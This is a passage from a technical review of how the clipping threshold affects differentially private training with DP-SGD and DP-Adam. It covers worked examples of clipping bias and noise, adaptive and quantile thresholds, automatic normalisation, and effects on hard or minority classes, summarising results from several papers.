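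This also explains why Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues find that the best learning rate for DP-SignSGD hardly depends on ε. DP-SignSGD uses only the sign of each coordinate of the noisy gradient, and they analyse it as a simpler stand-in for Adam. In their experiments, the best learning rate for DP-Adam also hardly depends on ε. Because the noise is in its denominator, DP-Adam automatically takes shorter steps as σ grows, while DP-SGD users have to search for the lower learning rate. That search can use up privacy budget if it runs on the private data.

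DP-Adam loses the ability to adapt the step size to each parameter. Suppose two parameters have steady gradients whose squares are 0.1 and 10 times the added noise term. Without noise, Adam would move both by η. With it, the formula gives 0.30η and 0.95η. (Tang and colleagues write 0.1 for the smaller one, which seems to be a mistake.) No single learning rate corrects both. Subtracting the known value (σC/B)² from v corrects them on average, and Tang and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 3.5 points.

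None of this corrects the direction error. Clipping changes the weights of the examples before Adam receives their sum, and the sum does not identify which examples lost weight. For −3, −3 and 9 with C = 1, the clipped average is zero at −2.5, so an Adam run with exact clipped gradients and a decaying η can settle there, as DP-SGD does.

### The cost of a large threshold

A larger threshold reduces the bias. In *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping (2024)*, a simplified form of the bound by Koloskova and colleagues goes to zero if η shrinks as about 1/√T and C grows as T^λ, with λ between 0 and ¼. That bound leaves out the privacy noise, which grows with C. Including it, and leaving out the small sampling variance, the expected squared error of one step's gradient estimate is

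```
error  =  ‖clipped average − true average‖²  +  d·σ²·C²/B²
```

Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, connect this error to training progress. For a smooth loss and η at most 1/L,

```
expected loss after the step  ≤  loss before  −  (η/2) · ( ‖∇f‖² − error )
```

A step is thus certain to help on average if the error is smaller than the squared length of the true gradient.

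The error is lowest at a threshold C between zero and the longest gradient length. At C = 0 the estimate is zero and the error is ‖∇f‖². If the average unit gradient points within 90° of the true gradient, raising C slightly from zero reduces the error, because the squared bias falls in proportion to C while the noise term grows only in proportion to C². Lowering C slightly from the longest gradient length also reduces the error, because the noise term falls in proportion to the change while the squared bias rises from zero only in proportion to the square of the change.

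Sedrakyan, Grosshans and Kashefi (2026), in *Private training in quantum machine learning*, apply this reasoning to a class of quantum models whose gradients have a known maximum length. They argue that such models may tolerate smaller thresholds than comparable classical networks.

The three gradients show the trade-off for B = 3, d = 2 and σ = 1. The last column gives the error that remains after multiplying the estimate by the best possible constant, as an ideally retuned learning rate would.

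| C | Squared bias | Noise | Error | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.81 | 0.001 | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.08 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.22 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 2.00 | 2.44 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 0 | 556 | 556 | 1.88 |

Without rescaling, the best threshold is 0.6. Rehn and colleagues prove that the best C is always either the length of one of the gradients, as here, or the solution of

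```
C  =  N·G / ( N·N + σ²d )
```

where G is the sum of the gradients longer than C and N is the sum of their unit vectors. For σ = 0.5, only the first gradient is longer than the best C, so N·G = 5, N·N = 1 and C = 5/1.5 = 3.33. More noise favours a smaller threshold as long as the gradients stay the same. They may not, because a noisier run learns less and its gradients can stay longer, and Rehn and colleagues argue that this is why a larger threshold can work better under strong privacy. The formula also uses the private gradients directly, so nobody can set C with it without spending extra privacy budget.

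The error column makes tiny thresholds look worse than they are because it includes the error from a gradient being too short, even when its direction is right. Rescaling removes that error, and every threshold up to 0.6 then does equally well. Rescaling can't fix the noise at a large threshold. At C = 50 the estimate is almost pure noise, so the best multiplier is close to zero and the remaining error is nearly the whole squared gradient, 1.88.

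For the small thresholds, 0.66 of the remaining 1.19 comes from the 36° turn in direction and would be there even without noise. A larger privacy budget can reduce the other 0.53, but no choice of η, σ or batch size reduces the 0.66.

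## Do small thresholds hurt in experiments?

Small thresholds usually reduce accuracy only slightly if the experimenter retunes the learning rate for each one. The exceptions are hard problems, where strong privacy, a weak pretrained model or difficult classes keep gradient norms large. On these problems, a well-chosen larger threshold has improved accuracy by up to about three percentage points over a very small one.

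In *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeat the common warning that too small a threshold distorts the gradient and hinders convergence. However, lowering the threshold C without raising the learning rate η also shortens the steps of plain DP-SGD, so an experiment can show slower convergence that comes from the shorter steps rather than the distortion.

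Dividing the clipped gradients by C, or using Adam, removes most of this effect, but some of it remains for gradients shorter than C. After division, a gradient of length 0.5 contributes 0.5 to the sum at C = 1 but only 0.05 at C = 10, so the larger threshold may need a higher learning rate. Rehn and colleagues found that the learning rate often matters so much that a less thorough search hides the effect of the threshold.

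### Good results with small thresholds

Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, fixed C at 0.1 in all their experiments and searched over batch sizes and learning rates. They used fixed filters that respond to edges and textures at several angles to turn each image into a list of features, and privately trained only the classifier that took these features as input. With ε at most 3, a linear classifier reached 98.7% on MNIST, 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and 67.0% on CIFAR-10. A small convolutional network on the same features reached 69.3% on CIFAR-10. The best earlier private network trained on raw pixels had reached 66.2% with a much weaker privacy guarantee, ε = 7.53. Tramèr and Boneh also tried changing the threshold during training and saw no gain.

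A year later, in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned public language models with DP-Adam at ε = 3 and ε = 8. Their best models came from a threshold so small that it clipped almost every gradient throughout training. At ε = 3, GPT-2 models that turned tables into sentences scored about 62 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text, compared with about 65 for an older kind of network trained without privacy.

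Li and colleagues also found that if the other settings are bad, a privately trained model can be barely better than an untrained one. For a fixed number of passes through the data, the best results needed both a large batch and a high learning rate. The small batches and low learning rates usually used for fine-tuning without privacy did considerably worse. Someone who used those settings to test several thresholds would mostly be comparing badly trained models.

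De and colleagues fixed C at 1, divided the update by C, and tuned the learning rate and the noise multiplier. Their 40-layer network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, reached 56.4% accuracy at ε = 1, 73.5% at ε = 4 and 81.4% at ε = 8, where the previous record was 71.7%. On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, a network pretrained on four billion other images reached 86.7% when fine-tuned at ε = 8 and 88.5% when fine-tuned without privacy.

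In one series of CIFAR-10 runs at ε = 8, De and colleagues started from a plain network and raised validation accuracy from 50.8% to 79.7% by adding better normalisation, larger batches, several altered copies of each image, and parameter averaging. They kept C at 1 throughout, so the threshold does not explain the gains. These runs show that high accuracy is possible with a fixed, fairly small threshold, but they cannot show that 1 was the best value.

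De and colleagues cite earlier findings that a wide range of small thresholds works nearly equally well after rescaling the learning rate. They suggest that reducing noise may therefore matter more than reducing clipping bias. Their network beat the fixed-filter models of Tramèr and Boneh at ε = 3, 70.7% to 69.3%, but the fixed filters did better at ε = 1, 60.3% to 56.4%. Many later papers copied a threshold of 0.1 or 1 from De and colleagues for quite different tasks. Rehn and colleagues tested whether reusing thresholds this way is safe.

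### A search over threshold, batch size and learning rate

Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on four main datasets and tried a wide range of thresholds on each.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 397 kinds of scene, very unequal class sizes | 87,002 | 0.1 to 42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 kinds of object, equal class sizes | 50,000 | 0.00001 to 10 |
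| Cassava | 5 classes of plant disease, unequal class sizes | about 6,000 | 0.1 to 42 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 discussion topics | about 18,000 | 0.001 to 42 |

The image experiments mainly used ViT-Tiny (about 5 million parameters) and the more capable ViT-Base (about 85 million), two transformers pretrained on a large public image collection. The text experiments used DistilBERT (about 66 million). The main image experiments trained only the classification layer and the scale and offset of the normalisation layers, around 1% of the parameters. The optimiser was DP-Adam, with the clipped gradients divided by C.

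Batch sizes ranged from 256 to the whole dataset. Each combination of dataset, model and training method had its own range of eight or ten learning rates. For ViT-Tiny on SUN397, the grid had eight thresholds, ten batch sizes and eight learning rates, or 640 combinations for each privacy level.

The best threshold was larger when the problem was harder. On SUN397, ViT-Tiny did best with a larger threshold at small ε than at large ε, and at ε = 0.25 its best threshold was larger than ViT-Base's. The same pattern appeared when Rehn and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights. ViT-Tiny at ε = 1 did best with C around 10, while ViT-Base at ε = 8 had similar accuracy at every threshold, with the small ones slightly ahead.

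Further runs with plain DP-SGD, and with a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, showed the same trend. On 20 Newsgroups the ordering was the same, but the differences in accuracy were small.

The best batch size also depended on difficulty. Rehn and colleagues fixed the number of passes through the data, so a larger batch meant fewer steps. At small ε, moderate batches could beat large ones, because they allowed more steps while the total noise over the run (σ times the square root of the number of steps) stayed about the same. Comparing thresholds at one fixed batch size can therefore favour the threshold that suits that size.

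When all the parameters were trained, by contrast, both easy and hard problems did best with very large thresholds, in a search that went up to 75. Rehn and colleagues think this is because full fine-tuning trains 50 to 200 times as many parameters, which makes the whole gradient longer. Most gradients were far longer than 1, and many were longer than 42. Whether a threshold is small depends on the length of the gradients, so a threshold of 1 can be small for one model or training method and large for another.

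### Why hard problems favour a larger threshold

If the gradients stay the same, more noise favours a smaller C. The C with the lowest error in one step is N·G/(N·N + σ²d), where, as before, G is the sum of the gradients longer than C and N is the sum of their unit vectors. For more noise to favour a larger C, the gradients must lengthen enough that N·G grows by a larger factor than N·N + σ²d.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 gradients of equal length ℓ, the average of their unit vectors has length 0.3, and there are 100,000 trainable parameters. Then N·N is 90,000 and N·G is 90,000ℓ. The best threshold is 0.47ℓ with σ = 1 and 0.18ℓ with σ = 2. But if the gradients in the σ = 2 run were more than 2.6 times as long as those in the σ = 1 run, the σ = 2 run would have the larger best threshold.

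Gradients stay larger in a noisier run because the model learns less. In the last layer of a classifier, an example's gradient is proportional to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the true label. This gap has norm at most 0.014 when the model gives the right class a probability of 99%, and at least 0.9 when it gives the right class 10%. If their features are of similar size, an example that the model still gets wrong therefore has a gradient more than 60 times as large as one that it has learned.

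Rehn and colleagues found that the gradient norms of ViT-Tiny on SUN397 shifted upwards during training as ε fell, at clipping thresholds C = 0.1, 1 and 42. A weaker pretrained model also shifts the norms upwards, because it starts with more examples that it cannot classify.

This explanation fits the results, but the formula does not establish it. The formula minimises the error of a single plain DP-SGD step, whereas most of the experiments used DP-Adam and retuned the learning rate. Retuning can correct an estimate that is too short, but it cannot correct the relative weights of the examples.

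### Clipping as reweighting

Rehn and colleagues measure this with the retained weight of a class, the average of min(1, C/‖g_i‖) over its examples. Suppose every example in an easy class has a gradient of length 0.5 and every example in a hard class has one of length 10.

| C | Weight of easy class | Weight of hard class | Ratio | Noise relative to C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
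| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.01 |

A small clipping threshold C reduces the weight of the hard class most. Lowering C further below 0.5 does not change the ratio between the classes' weights. Raising C restores the balance between the classes but adds more noise.

The measured weights on SUN397 followed this pattern. With a small threshold, the retained weight fell steeply from the easy classes to the hard ones, and the fall was steeper for ViT-Tiny and for small ε. A larger threshold made the fall less steep, raised accuracy on the hard classes and slightly lowered it on the easy ones. The accuracies are better evidence of harm than the weights, because any class the model has failed to learn has large gradients and a low retained weight, whatever caused the failure.

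Reweighting also explains why a popular way of choosing C can fail. *How to DP-fy ML* recommends training without noise to find the smallest threshold that only slightly lowers accuracy, then using that threshold in the private run. According to Rehn and colleagues, this works only if the noise does not make the problem much harder. Otherwise gradients are larger in the private run than in the noiseless one, and the chosen threshold clips far more of them.

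### A very small threshold against a tuned one

Automatic clipping, which rescales every gradient to about the same length, behaves almost like clipping with a tiny threshold. Rehn and colleagues compared it with the best fixed threshold for ViT-Tiny, tuning the batch size and learning rate for both. They averaged accuracy over three random seeds and over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

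| Dataset | ε | Automatic clipping | Tuned threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 0.5 | 40.3% | 43.0% | 2.7 |
| SUN397 | 2 | 58.4% | 60.1% | 1.7 |
| SUN397 | 8 | 65.0% | 66.0% | 1.0 |
| Cassava | 0.5 | 60.4% | 63.7% | 3.3 |
| Cassava | 2 | 75.4% | 75.9% | 0.5 |
| Cassava | 8 | 81.2% | 81.4% | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 78.1% | 78.6% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 83.0% | 83.2% | 0.2 |
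| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 84.6% | 84.7% | 0.1 |

The tuned threshold did better in every comparison, but the margin matters only on the harder datasets and at small ε. The smallest margins may be due to chance, because the tuned runs had an extra setting to choose, and the best of several similar results tends to look slightly better by luck. On Cassava at ε = 8, the three automatic runs ranged from 79.9% to 82.5%, which covers the whole gap between the tuned and automatic results.

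The larger margins on SUN397 and Cassava are consistent with the reweighting explanation, since both datasets have classes of unequal size and CIFAR-100 does not. But the datasets also differ in number of examples and in how closely they resemble the pretraining images, so class balance may not be the only reason.

### Clipping with and without noise

None of these comparisons separates the harm caused by clipping from the harm caused by noise. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, removed the noise and kept the clipping. They trained RoBERTa-base, a language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using LoRA, a batch size of 2,000 and 400 steps. They compared these runs with private runs at ε = 6.7, and repeated the comparison at C = 0.1, 1 and 10 and with automatic clipping.

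In all four settings, the private run had a higher validation loss than the matching noiseless run at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400. The gap was largest at step 50 or 100 and then narrowed. At C = 10, the final losses were similar. Dadsetan and Rudzicz conclude that noise slows the early part of training.

The run with the largest threshold, C = 10, was the slowest to start learning. At step 100, all four private runs were still at 50.9% accuracy, the same as always predicting the more common label. By step 150, the runs with C = 0.1, C = 1 and automatic clipping had reached between 89.3% and 89.9%, while the run with C = 10 was still at 50.9%. Excess noise would explain this delay if C = 10 was well above most gradient lengths. The delay did not prevent the model from learning, since the paper's main experiments, also at C = 10, reached an average accuracy of 91.8% by step 400.

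Another of their experiments also suggests that noise plays a role. When they filtered out part of the noise after each private step, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee, the run with C = 10 reached 90.1% at step 150.

The study provides less evidence about the harm from clipping. A noiseless clipped run has the same kind of bias as a private one, so measuring that bias would require a third run without clipping. For some combinations of model and dataset, a substantial gap in final loss remained, and Dadsetan and Rudzicz leave open how much of it is due to noise and how much to clipping. They also list a single learning rate, 0.0005, for their classification runs, so the ranking of the thresholds may partly reflect which one suited that rate.

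### Who loses accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a large drop for a small group. According to Esipova and colleagues, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov observed in 2019 that DP-SGD widens existing accuracy gaps for under-represented groups, and suggested unbalanced data as the cause. Later researchers found counterexamples and pointed instead to groups with large gradients, which clipping shrinks most.

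Esipova and colleagues measured the loss for each group in two image tasks, with C = 1 and σ = 0.8. In the first, 8s made up about 1% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. In the second, the network classified celebrities in photographs as men or women, and a minority of the celebrities wore glasses.

| Group | Without privacy | DP-SGD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 9 points |
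| Digit 8 (rare) | 84.3% | 26.3% | 58 points |
| Faces without glasses | 95.8% | 86.5% | 9 points |
| Faces with glasses | 89.7% | 74.0% | 16 points |

The privacy budgets were ε = 5.9 for the digits and 2.5 for the faces. Men and women also had unequal losses on two census datasets that had about as many men as women, so a group does not have to be small to be harmed.

To find the cause of the unequal harm between groups, Esipova and colleagues split the extra loss that a group suffers in one step into three parts. The first two come from clipping, which changes the length and the direction of the average gradient. The third comes from noise and is proportional to σ²C² and to how sharply the group's loss curves. They attribute most of the unequal harm to the change in direction, which also did more damage than the change in length in their noiseless test.

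They then tested this by scaling nearly all gradients by the same factor, which leaves the direction of the average almost unchanged. At the same ε, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 65.5% on the rare 8s and from 74.0% to 84.5% on faces with glasses.

This is good evidence that the direction error causes much of the damage, but it does not account for all of it. Even after the correction, accuracy on the 8s was 19 points below the non-private result. Esipova and colleagues also note that the contributions from single steps cannot be added up to explain the final gap, because each step starts from different parameters. Noise and clipping probably reinforce each other here, through the mechanism Rehn and colleagues describe for hard classes. Noise slows learning on a rare group, so the group's gradients stay long and clipping gives it less weight.

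Esipova and colleagues did not compare several thresholds, so their results do not show that a small C is worse for minorities than a larger one. Experiments by Rehn and colleagues suggest that a small C is worse for hard classes, but hard classes are not necessarily rare.

### When is a small threshold safe?

A small threshold C is a reasonable default for fine-tuning a strong pretrained model on a task similar to its pretraining, when the classes are similar in size and ε is about 2 or more. On CIFAR-100 at ε of 2 or more, automatic clipping lowered the accuracy of even the less capable ViT-Tiny by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The learning rate must be tuned either for that threshold or after dividing the update by C.

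A small threshold is riskier when ε is below 1, when the pretrained model is weak, or when accuracy on rare or difficult groups matters. It is also a poor choice when training all the parameters of a large model, whose gradients may be dozens of times longer than the usual thresholds. In these cases, thresholds of 10 or more are worth trying, with the learning rate and batch size retuned for each.

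Each run in a grid search of 640 uses the private data, and picking the best one reveals a little more about those data than a single run does. Tramèr and Boneh say they did not count this extra privacy loss in their reported results, as do De and colleagues. If someone has only the private dataset to tune on, a gain of half a point from a better threshold may not justify the privacy budget used to find it. A gain of three points, or a large gain for one group, is more likely to justify it. A similar public dataset can sometimes supply a good starting value without using any of the budget.

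## Does adapting the threshold or normalising gradients solve the problem?

Adaptive thresholds and normalisation make DP-SGD easier to tune, but they do not correct the direction of the average gradient. An adaptive threshold follows the gradient lengths as they change during training. Normalisation drops the threshold and rescales every gradient to a similar length. Both can reduce the number of training runs needed for tuning, which saves privacy budget when tuning uses the private data. Under both methods, long gradients still lose weight relative to short ones, and on skewed data an adaptive threshold can leave the model further from the optimum than a fixed one.

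A poorly chosen clipping threshold can make training fail. Bu and colleagues cite a ResNet-18 trained privately on ImageNet whose accuracy fell from 45% to 31% when the threshold doubled, and to 0.1% when it quadrupled.

### Following a quantile

Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, set C to a quantile of the current lengths, usually the median. They work in federated learning, where many phones each train on their own data and send in the change to the parameters. Clipping and noise therefore apply to users' updates instead of examples' gradients, but the method works the same way for both.

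At each step, the algorithm measures the fraction b of the batch with length at most C and moves C towards the target quantile p:

```
C_new = C · exp( −η_C · (b − p) )
```

The threshold C falls if more than a fraction p of the updates fit under it, and otherwise rises. The rule multiplies C instead of adding to it, with step size η_C = 0.2, so C can change by orders of magnitude quickly. If p = ½ and every update is longer than C, C grows by 10.5% per round and tenfold in 23 rounds. Andrew and colleagues therefore start C at a low value of 0.1 to avoid adding a lot of noise in the first rounds, as a high start would.

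The fraction b depends on private data, so the algorithm adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_b = B/20 to the count behind it. That gives b an error of about 0.05. One user changes the count by 1, or by only ½ if each user contributes +½ or −½ instead of 1 or 0. To keep the total privacy loss of a noise multiplier σ, the updates need the slightly larger multiplier

```
σ_updates = 1 / √( 1/σ² − 1/(2σ_b)² )
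```

For σ = 1 and B = 100 this is 1.005, so the adaptive threshold costs 0.5% more noise.

Andrew and colleagues compared clipping at the median with clipping at the best of five fixed thresholds on six tasks. For each task, they raised the noise to just below the level that reduced performance by more than 5%, and they retuned the learning rate for both methods.

| Task | Best fixed C | Median | Best fixed |
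|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.98 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Handwritten characters | 0.37 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Compressing characters (error, lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 0.95 | 56.4 | 56.3 |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 0.30 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Stack Overflow, tags | 16 | 51.5 | 56.1 |

The best fixed clipping threshold varied by a factor of more than 50 across tasks, but clipping at the median norm did about as well on five tasks without a threshold search. On the tag task, the best fixed threshold was the smallest one tried, so the median was probably too high.

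These runs used noise multipliers of at most 0.1 with 100 users per round, which gives no serious privacy. Andrew and colleagues argue that scaling up the number of users and the noise together would give similar accuracy. They estimate that the Stack Overflow tasks would need 8,550 users per round, out of a million, to reach ε = 5.

### The bias of a quantile threshold

Shulgin and Richtárik, in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping*, analyse an idealised version that knows the exact quantile at every step. At least a fraction p of the gradients then keep their full weight, so the average weight w is at least p. If the gradient spread is s,

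```
‖ clipped average − w·∇f ‖  ≤  s·√(1 − p)
```

At a fixed point the clipped average is zero, but the true gradient can be as long as s·√(1−p)/p, where s is the standard deviation of the per-example gradients and p is the quantile of their norms used as the clipping threshold. This limit is 1.41s for the median and 0.35s for p = 0.9. It does not depend on the learning rate, so smaller steps do not reduce it.

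The quantile p also limits the learning rate η. The convergence theorem requires η to be below p/L, where L is the smoothness constant, because the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to p. More aggressive clipping therefore requires a smaller learning rate under the theorem. In practice, however, Andrew and colleagues searched learning rates up to ten times the unclipped one to compensate for the gradient length that clipping removes. The theorem's condition is sufficient for convergence, but it does not indicate how to tune the learning rate.

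In Shulgin and Richtárik's method, raising the clipping quantile p towards 1 during training can remove the bias. Up to constants, p at step t is 1 − t^(−⅓) and the step size η is t^(−⅔), so p reaches 0.9 after 1,000 steps and 0.99 after a million. The gradient length then shrinks only as T^(−⅙) over T steps, so halving it takes 64 times as many steps, compared with 16 times for ordinary SGD. In private training, the rising threshold also increases the noise, and their bound understates the effect of this noise because it leaves out the number of parameters.

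### When the threshold collapses

Clipping at the median gradient length can give a worse result than a fixed threshold. For the numbers −3, −3 and 9, two of the three gradients always have length |x + 3|, so this is the median at every x. At the optimum, x = 1, the gradients are 4, 4 and −8. Clipping at 4 changes them to 4, 4 and −4, so x moves down. As x approaches −3, the two equal gradients shrink and the threshold C shrinks with them, so the example at 9 loses its influence. Training ends at −3, further from the optimum than the −2.5 reached with a fixed threshold of 1.

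(Shulgin and Richtárik illustrate the bias with a similar two-group dataset, but their formula for the fixed point uses a threshold of 1 instead of the median. With the actual median, training ends exactly on the larger group.)

*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) reports the same collapse in a dataset with 60% of its points near 0 and 40% near 1. The mean is 0.4, but the adaptive threshold shrank until the estimate reached 0. A target quantile well above 0.6 would prevent this, but nobody knows in advance how large the minority is, and extreme quantiles are hard to estimate. In a neural network, the examples the model has learned correspond to the majority.

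Their remedy is a floor under the threshold:

```
C_new = max( C_min,  C · exp( η_C · (a − ½) ) )
```

Here a is the noisy fraction of gradients longer than 2.5C. The rule settles where half the gradients are longer than 2.5C, so C is 0.4 times the median length and clips well over half the gradients even without a collapse.

For −3, −3 and 9, a floor of 8 recovers the optimum. A floor of 1 gives the same −2.5 as a fixed threshold of 1, so the result still depends on choosing the floor well.

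Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every method, along with any floor or threshold it used, and averaged results over ten runs. On Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST with few 8s, an adaptive threshold with a floor gave worst-class accuracy over 10 points higher than one without a floor, 7 points higher than automatic clipping, and 5 points higher than a tuned constant threshold. The advantage was clearest at medium and large ε, and it was small for a ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST. A floor of 0.1 performed close to the tuned floor in all their settings, so using it would avoid most of the search.

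### Choosing the threshold by expected error

*DC-SGD* (Wei, Li et al., 2025) estimates the whole distribution of per-example gradient lengths. At each step, it sorts the lengths into a histogram of 20 bins and adds noise with standard deviation 5 to each bin. Each example falls into one bin, so the histogram's sensitivity is 1. At σ = 1, the histogram requires about 2% more noise on the gradients for the same privacy guarantee.

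One version sets C to a percentile. The other, DC-SGD-E, picks the C that minimises

```
d·σ²·C²/B²  +  average of max(‖g_i‖ − C, 0)²
```

The first term is the noise, and the second is the average squared length of the part of each gradient that clipping removes. The second term is never smaller than the squared clipping bias and can be much larger, because it ignores cancellation between the removed parts. The rule therefore tends to give a larger threshold than the one with the lowest error. For the three gradients used earlier, at σ = 1, it gives C = 3, while the error is lowest at C = 0.6.

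The test results depend on whether the search for the clipping threshold C uses privacy budget. The table gives accuracy at a total ε of 2 with DP-Adam at its default learning rate. In the first pair of columns, the DP-SGD runs for all the thresholds tried share that ε.

| Task | DP-SGD, search counted | DC-SGD-E, search counted | DP-SGD, search free | DC-SGD-E, search free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
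| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 33.3% | 43.9% | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| House numbers, ResNet-34 | 69.8% | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Question answering, BERT | 72.8% | 74.1% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| MNIST, small network | 94.2% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 94.2% |

Most of the gain comes from skipping the search for a threshold rather than from finding a better one. The setting was also weak for private training. With a batch size of 256, DP-SGD reached only about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, while De and colleagues reached 73.5% at the same ε.

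Wei and colleagues also prove a convergence bound, but for DC-SGD-E it includes the constant term G², where G is the assumed limit on every gradient's length. The true gradient can never be longer than G, so the bound guarantees nothing beyond that assumption.

### Dividing by the length

In June 2022, two groups independently proposed the same way to drop C. Bu and colleagues called it automatic clipping, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Normalized/Clipped SGD with Perturbation for Differentially Private Non-Convex Optimization*, called it normalised SGD. Both replace clipping with

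```
g / (‖g‖ + r)
```

where r is a small constant, 0.01 by default in automatic clipping. The result is always shorter than 1, so noise with standard deviation σ gives the same privacy as before. The learning rate now sets the step length alone.

With r = 0, every gradient has length exactly 1. Bu and colleagues argue for this choice because, among all weightings that keep each gradient within length 1, it gives the largest inner product with the true sum, provided that no example's gradient points against the sum. That condition fails in the three-gradient example, where (0, −2) points against the sum, (3.6, 2). A large inner product also does not guarantee a good direction, because the inner product grows with the length of the weighted sum.

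With a positive r, longer gradients still give longer results, and the result shrinks to zero as the gradient does. Opposing gradients of different lengths therefore no longer cancel completely. The table shows this for the numbers −3 and 3 at x = 2, where plain normalisation stalls. It also gives the fixed point for −3, −3 and 9, whose optimum is 1.

| r | Average step direction at x = 2, for −3 and 3 | Fixed point for −3, −3 and 9 |
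|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | −2.99 |
| 1 | 0.17 | −2.15 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

At the default r = 0.01, the pull back to the centre is tiny, and the fixed point on the lopsided data hardly moves. A large r reduces the bias, but it also shrinks every normalised gradient without reducing the noise, so the noise is relatively larger, as it is with a large threshold.

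### What the convergence theorems assume

Bu and colleagues prove that, for any r above zero, the true gradient converges to zero at the rate T^(−¼), the same as for ordinary SGD. With r = 0, their bound never falls below the gradient spread. The proof assumes a smooth loss, a finite spread, and per-example gradients distributed symmetrically around their average. The symmetry assumption excludes datasets like −3, −3 and 9, so the theorem shows that a positive r prevents the stalling but does not address the direction error.

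Instead of symmetry, Yang and colleagues assume that each example's gradient differs from the true gradient by at most τ₀ plus a fraction of the true gradient's length. They also assume that r exceeds τ₀. Their bound has a remainder of order τ₀²/r that more steps or more data cannot remove. For ordinary clipping under the same assumptions, they prove convergence without any remainder once the threshold C exceeds about 2τ₀.

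Near the optimum, a large enough clipping threshold leaves gradients unchanged, but normalisation still gives longer gradients less weight. For the values −3, −3 and 9, clipping at 9 reaches the optimum, while normalisation with r = 9 stops at 0, where the remaining gradient has length 1. The theorem's upper bound on this length is 84, so the bound is very loose in this case.

### What normalisation saves

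The main practical gain from normalising gradients is a shorter hyperparameter search. Yang and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with seven learning rates, five values of r from 0.0001 to 1, and five clipping thresholds from 0.1 to 12.8. Accuracy barely changed with r under normalisation, but under clipping it depended on the threshold and the learning rate together. The best accuracies of the two methods were similar, at up to 66%. Yang and colleagues did not divide the clipped updates by the threshold, which would have removed part of this dependence.

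Bu and colleagues found that automatic clipping beat a fixed threshold by 0.06 to 0.42 points on eight image tasks and cut tuning effort about fivefold. On GPT-2, where a threshold of 0.1 already shortened every gradient, plain normalisation gave identical scores. But in Rehn and colleagues' comparison on harder tasks, a tuned threshold won by up to 3.3 points.

### Limiting the weight of short gradients

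Dividing by ‖g‖ + r multiplies a very short gradient by up to 1/r, which is 100 at the default r. Xia, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping*, call this a mistake. In a network training on MNIST, they found that the shortest gradients were almost perpendicular to the batch average, or slightly opposed to it, while longer ones were better aligned with it. This is partly because a longer gradient contributes more to the average.

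Their method, DP-PSAC, multiplies each gradient by

```
weight = 1 / ( ‖g‖ + r/(‖g‖ + r) )
```

For a long gradient, the second term is negligible and the weight is about 1/‖g‖, as in automatic clipping. For a gradient near zero, the second term and the weight are both close to 1. In between, the weight peaks at 1/(2√r − r), which is 5.3 for r = 0.01. The weighted gradient still has norm at most 1, so the privacy analysis does not change. The table compares the weights for r = 0.01.

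| Gradient length | Clipping at C = 1 | Automatic clipping | DP-PSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Automatic clipping gives the shortest gradient 500 times the weight of the longest, compared with 20 times for DP-PSAC and 10 times for ordinary clipping with a threshold of 1.

Xia, Shen and colleagues prove convergence under the same distance assumption as Yang and colleagues, but without requiring r to exceed τ₀. The remainder in their bound grows as 1/√r when r is small, instead of 1/r. But a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller bias. For −3, −3 and 9 with r = 0.01, DP-PSAC stops at −2.90, slightly closer to the optimum than automatic clipping, which stops at −2.99. With r = 1, the largest value that the theorem allows, DP-PSAC stops at −2.39, farther from the optimum than automatic clipping at −2.15. Both methods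 stay far from the optimum in this example because the one long gradient loses weight, not because the short ones gain it.

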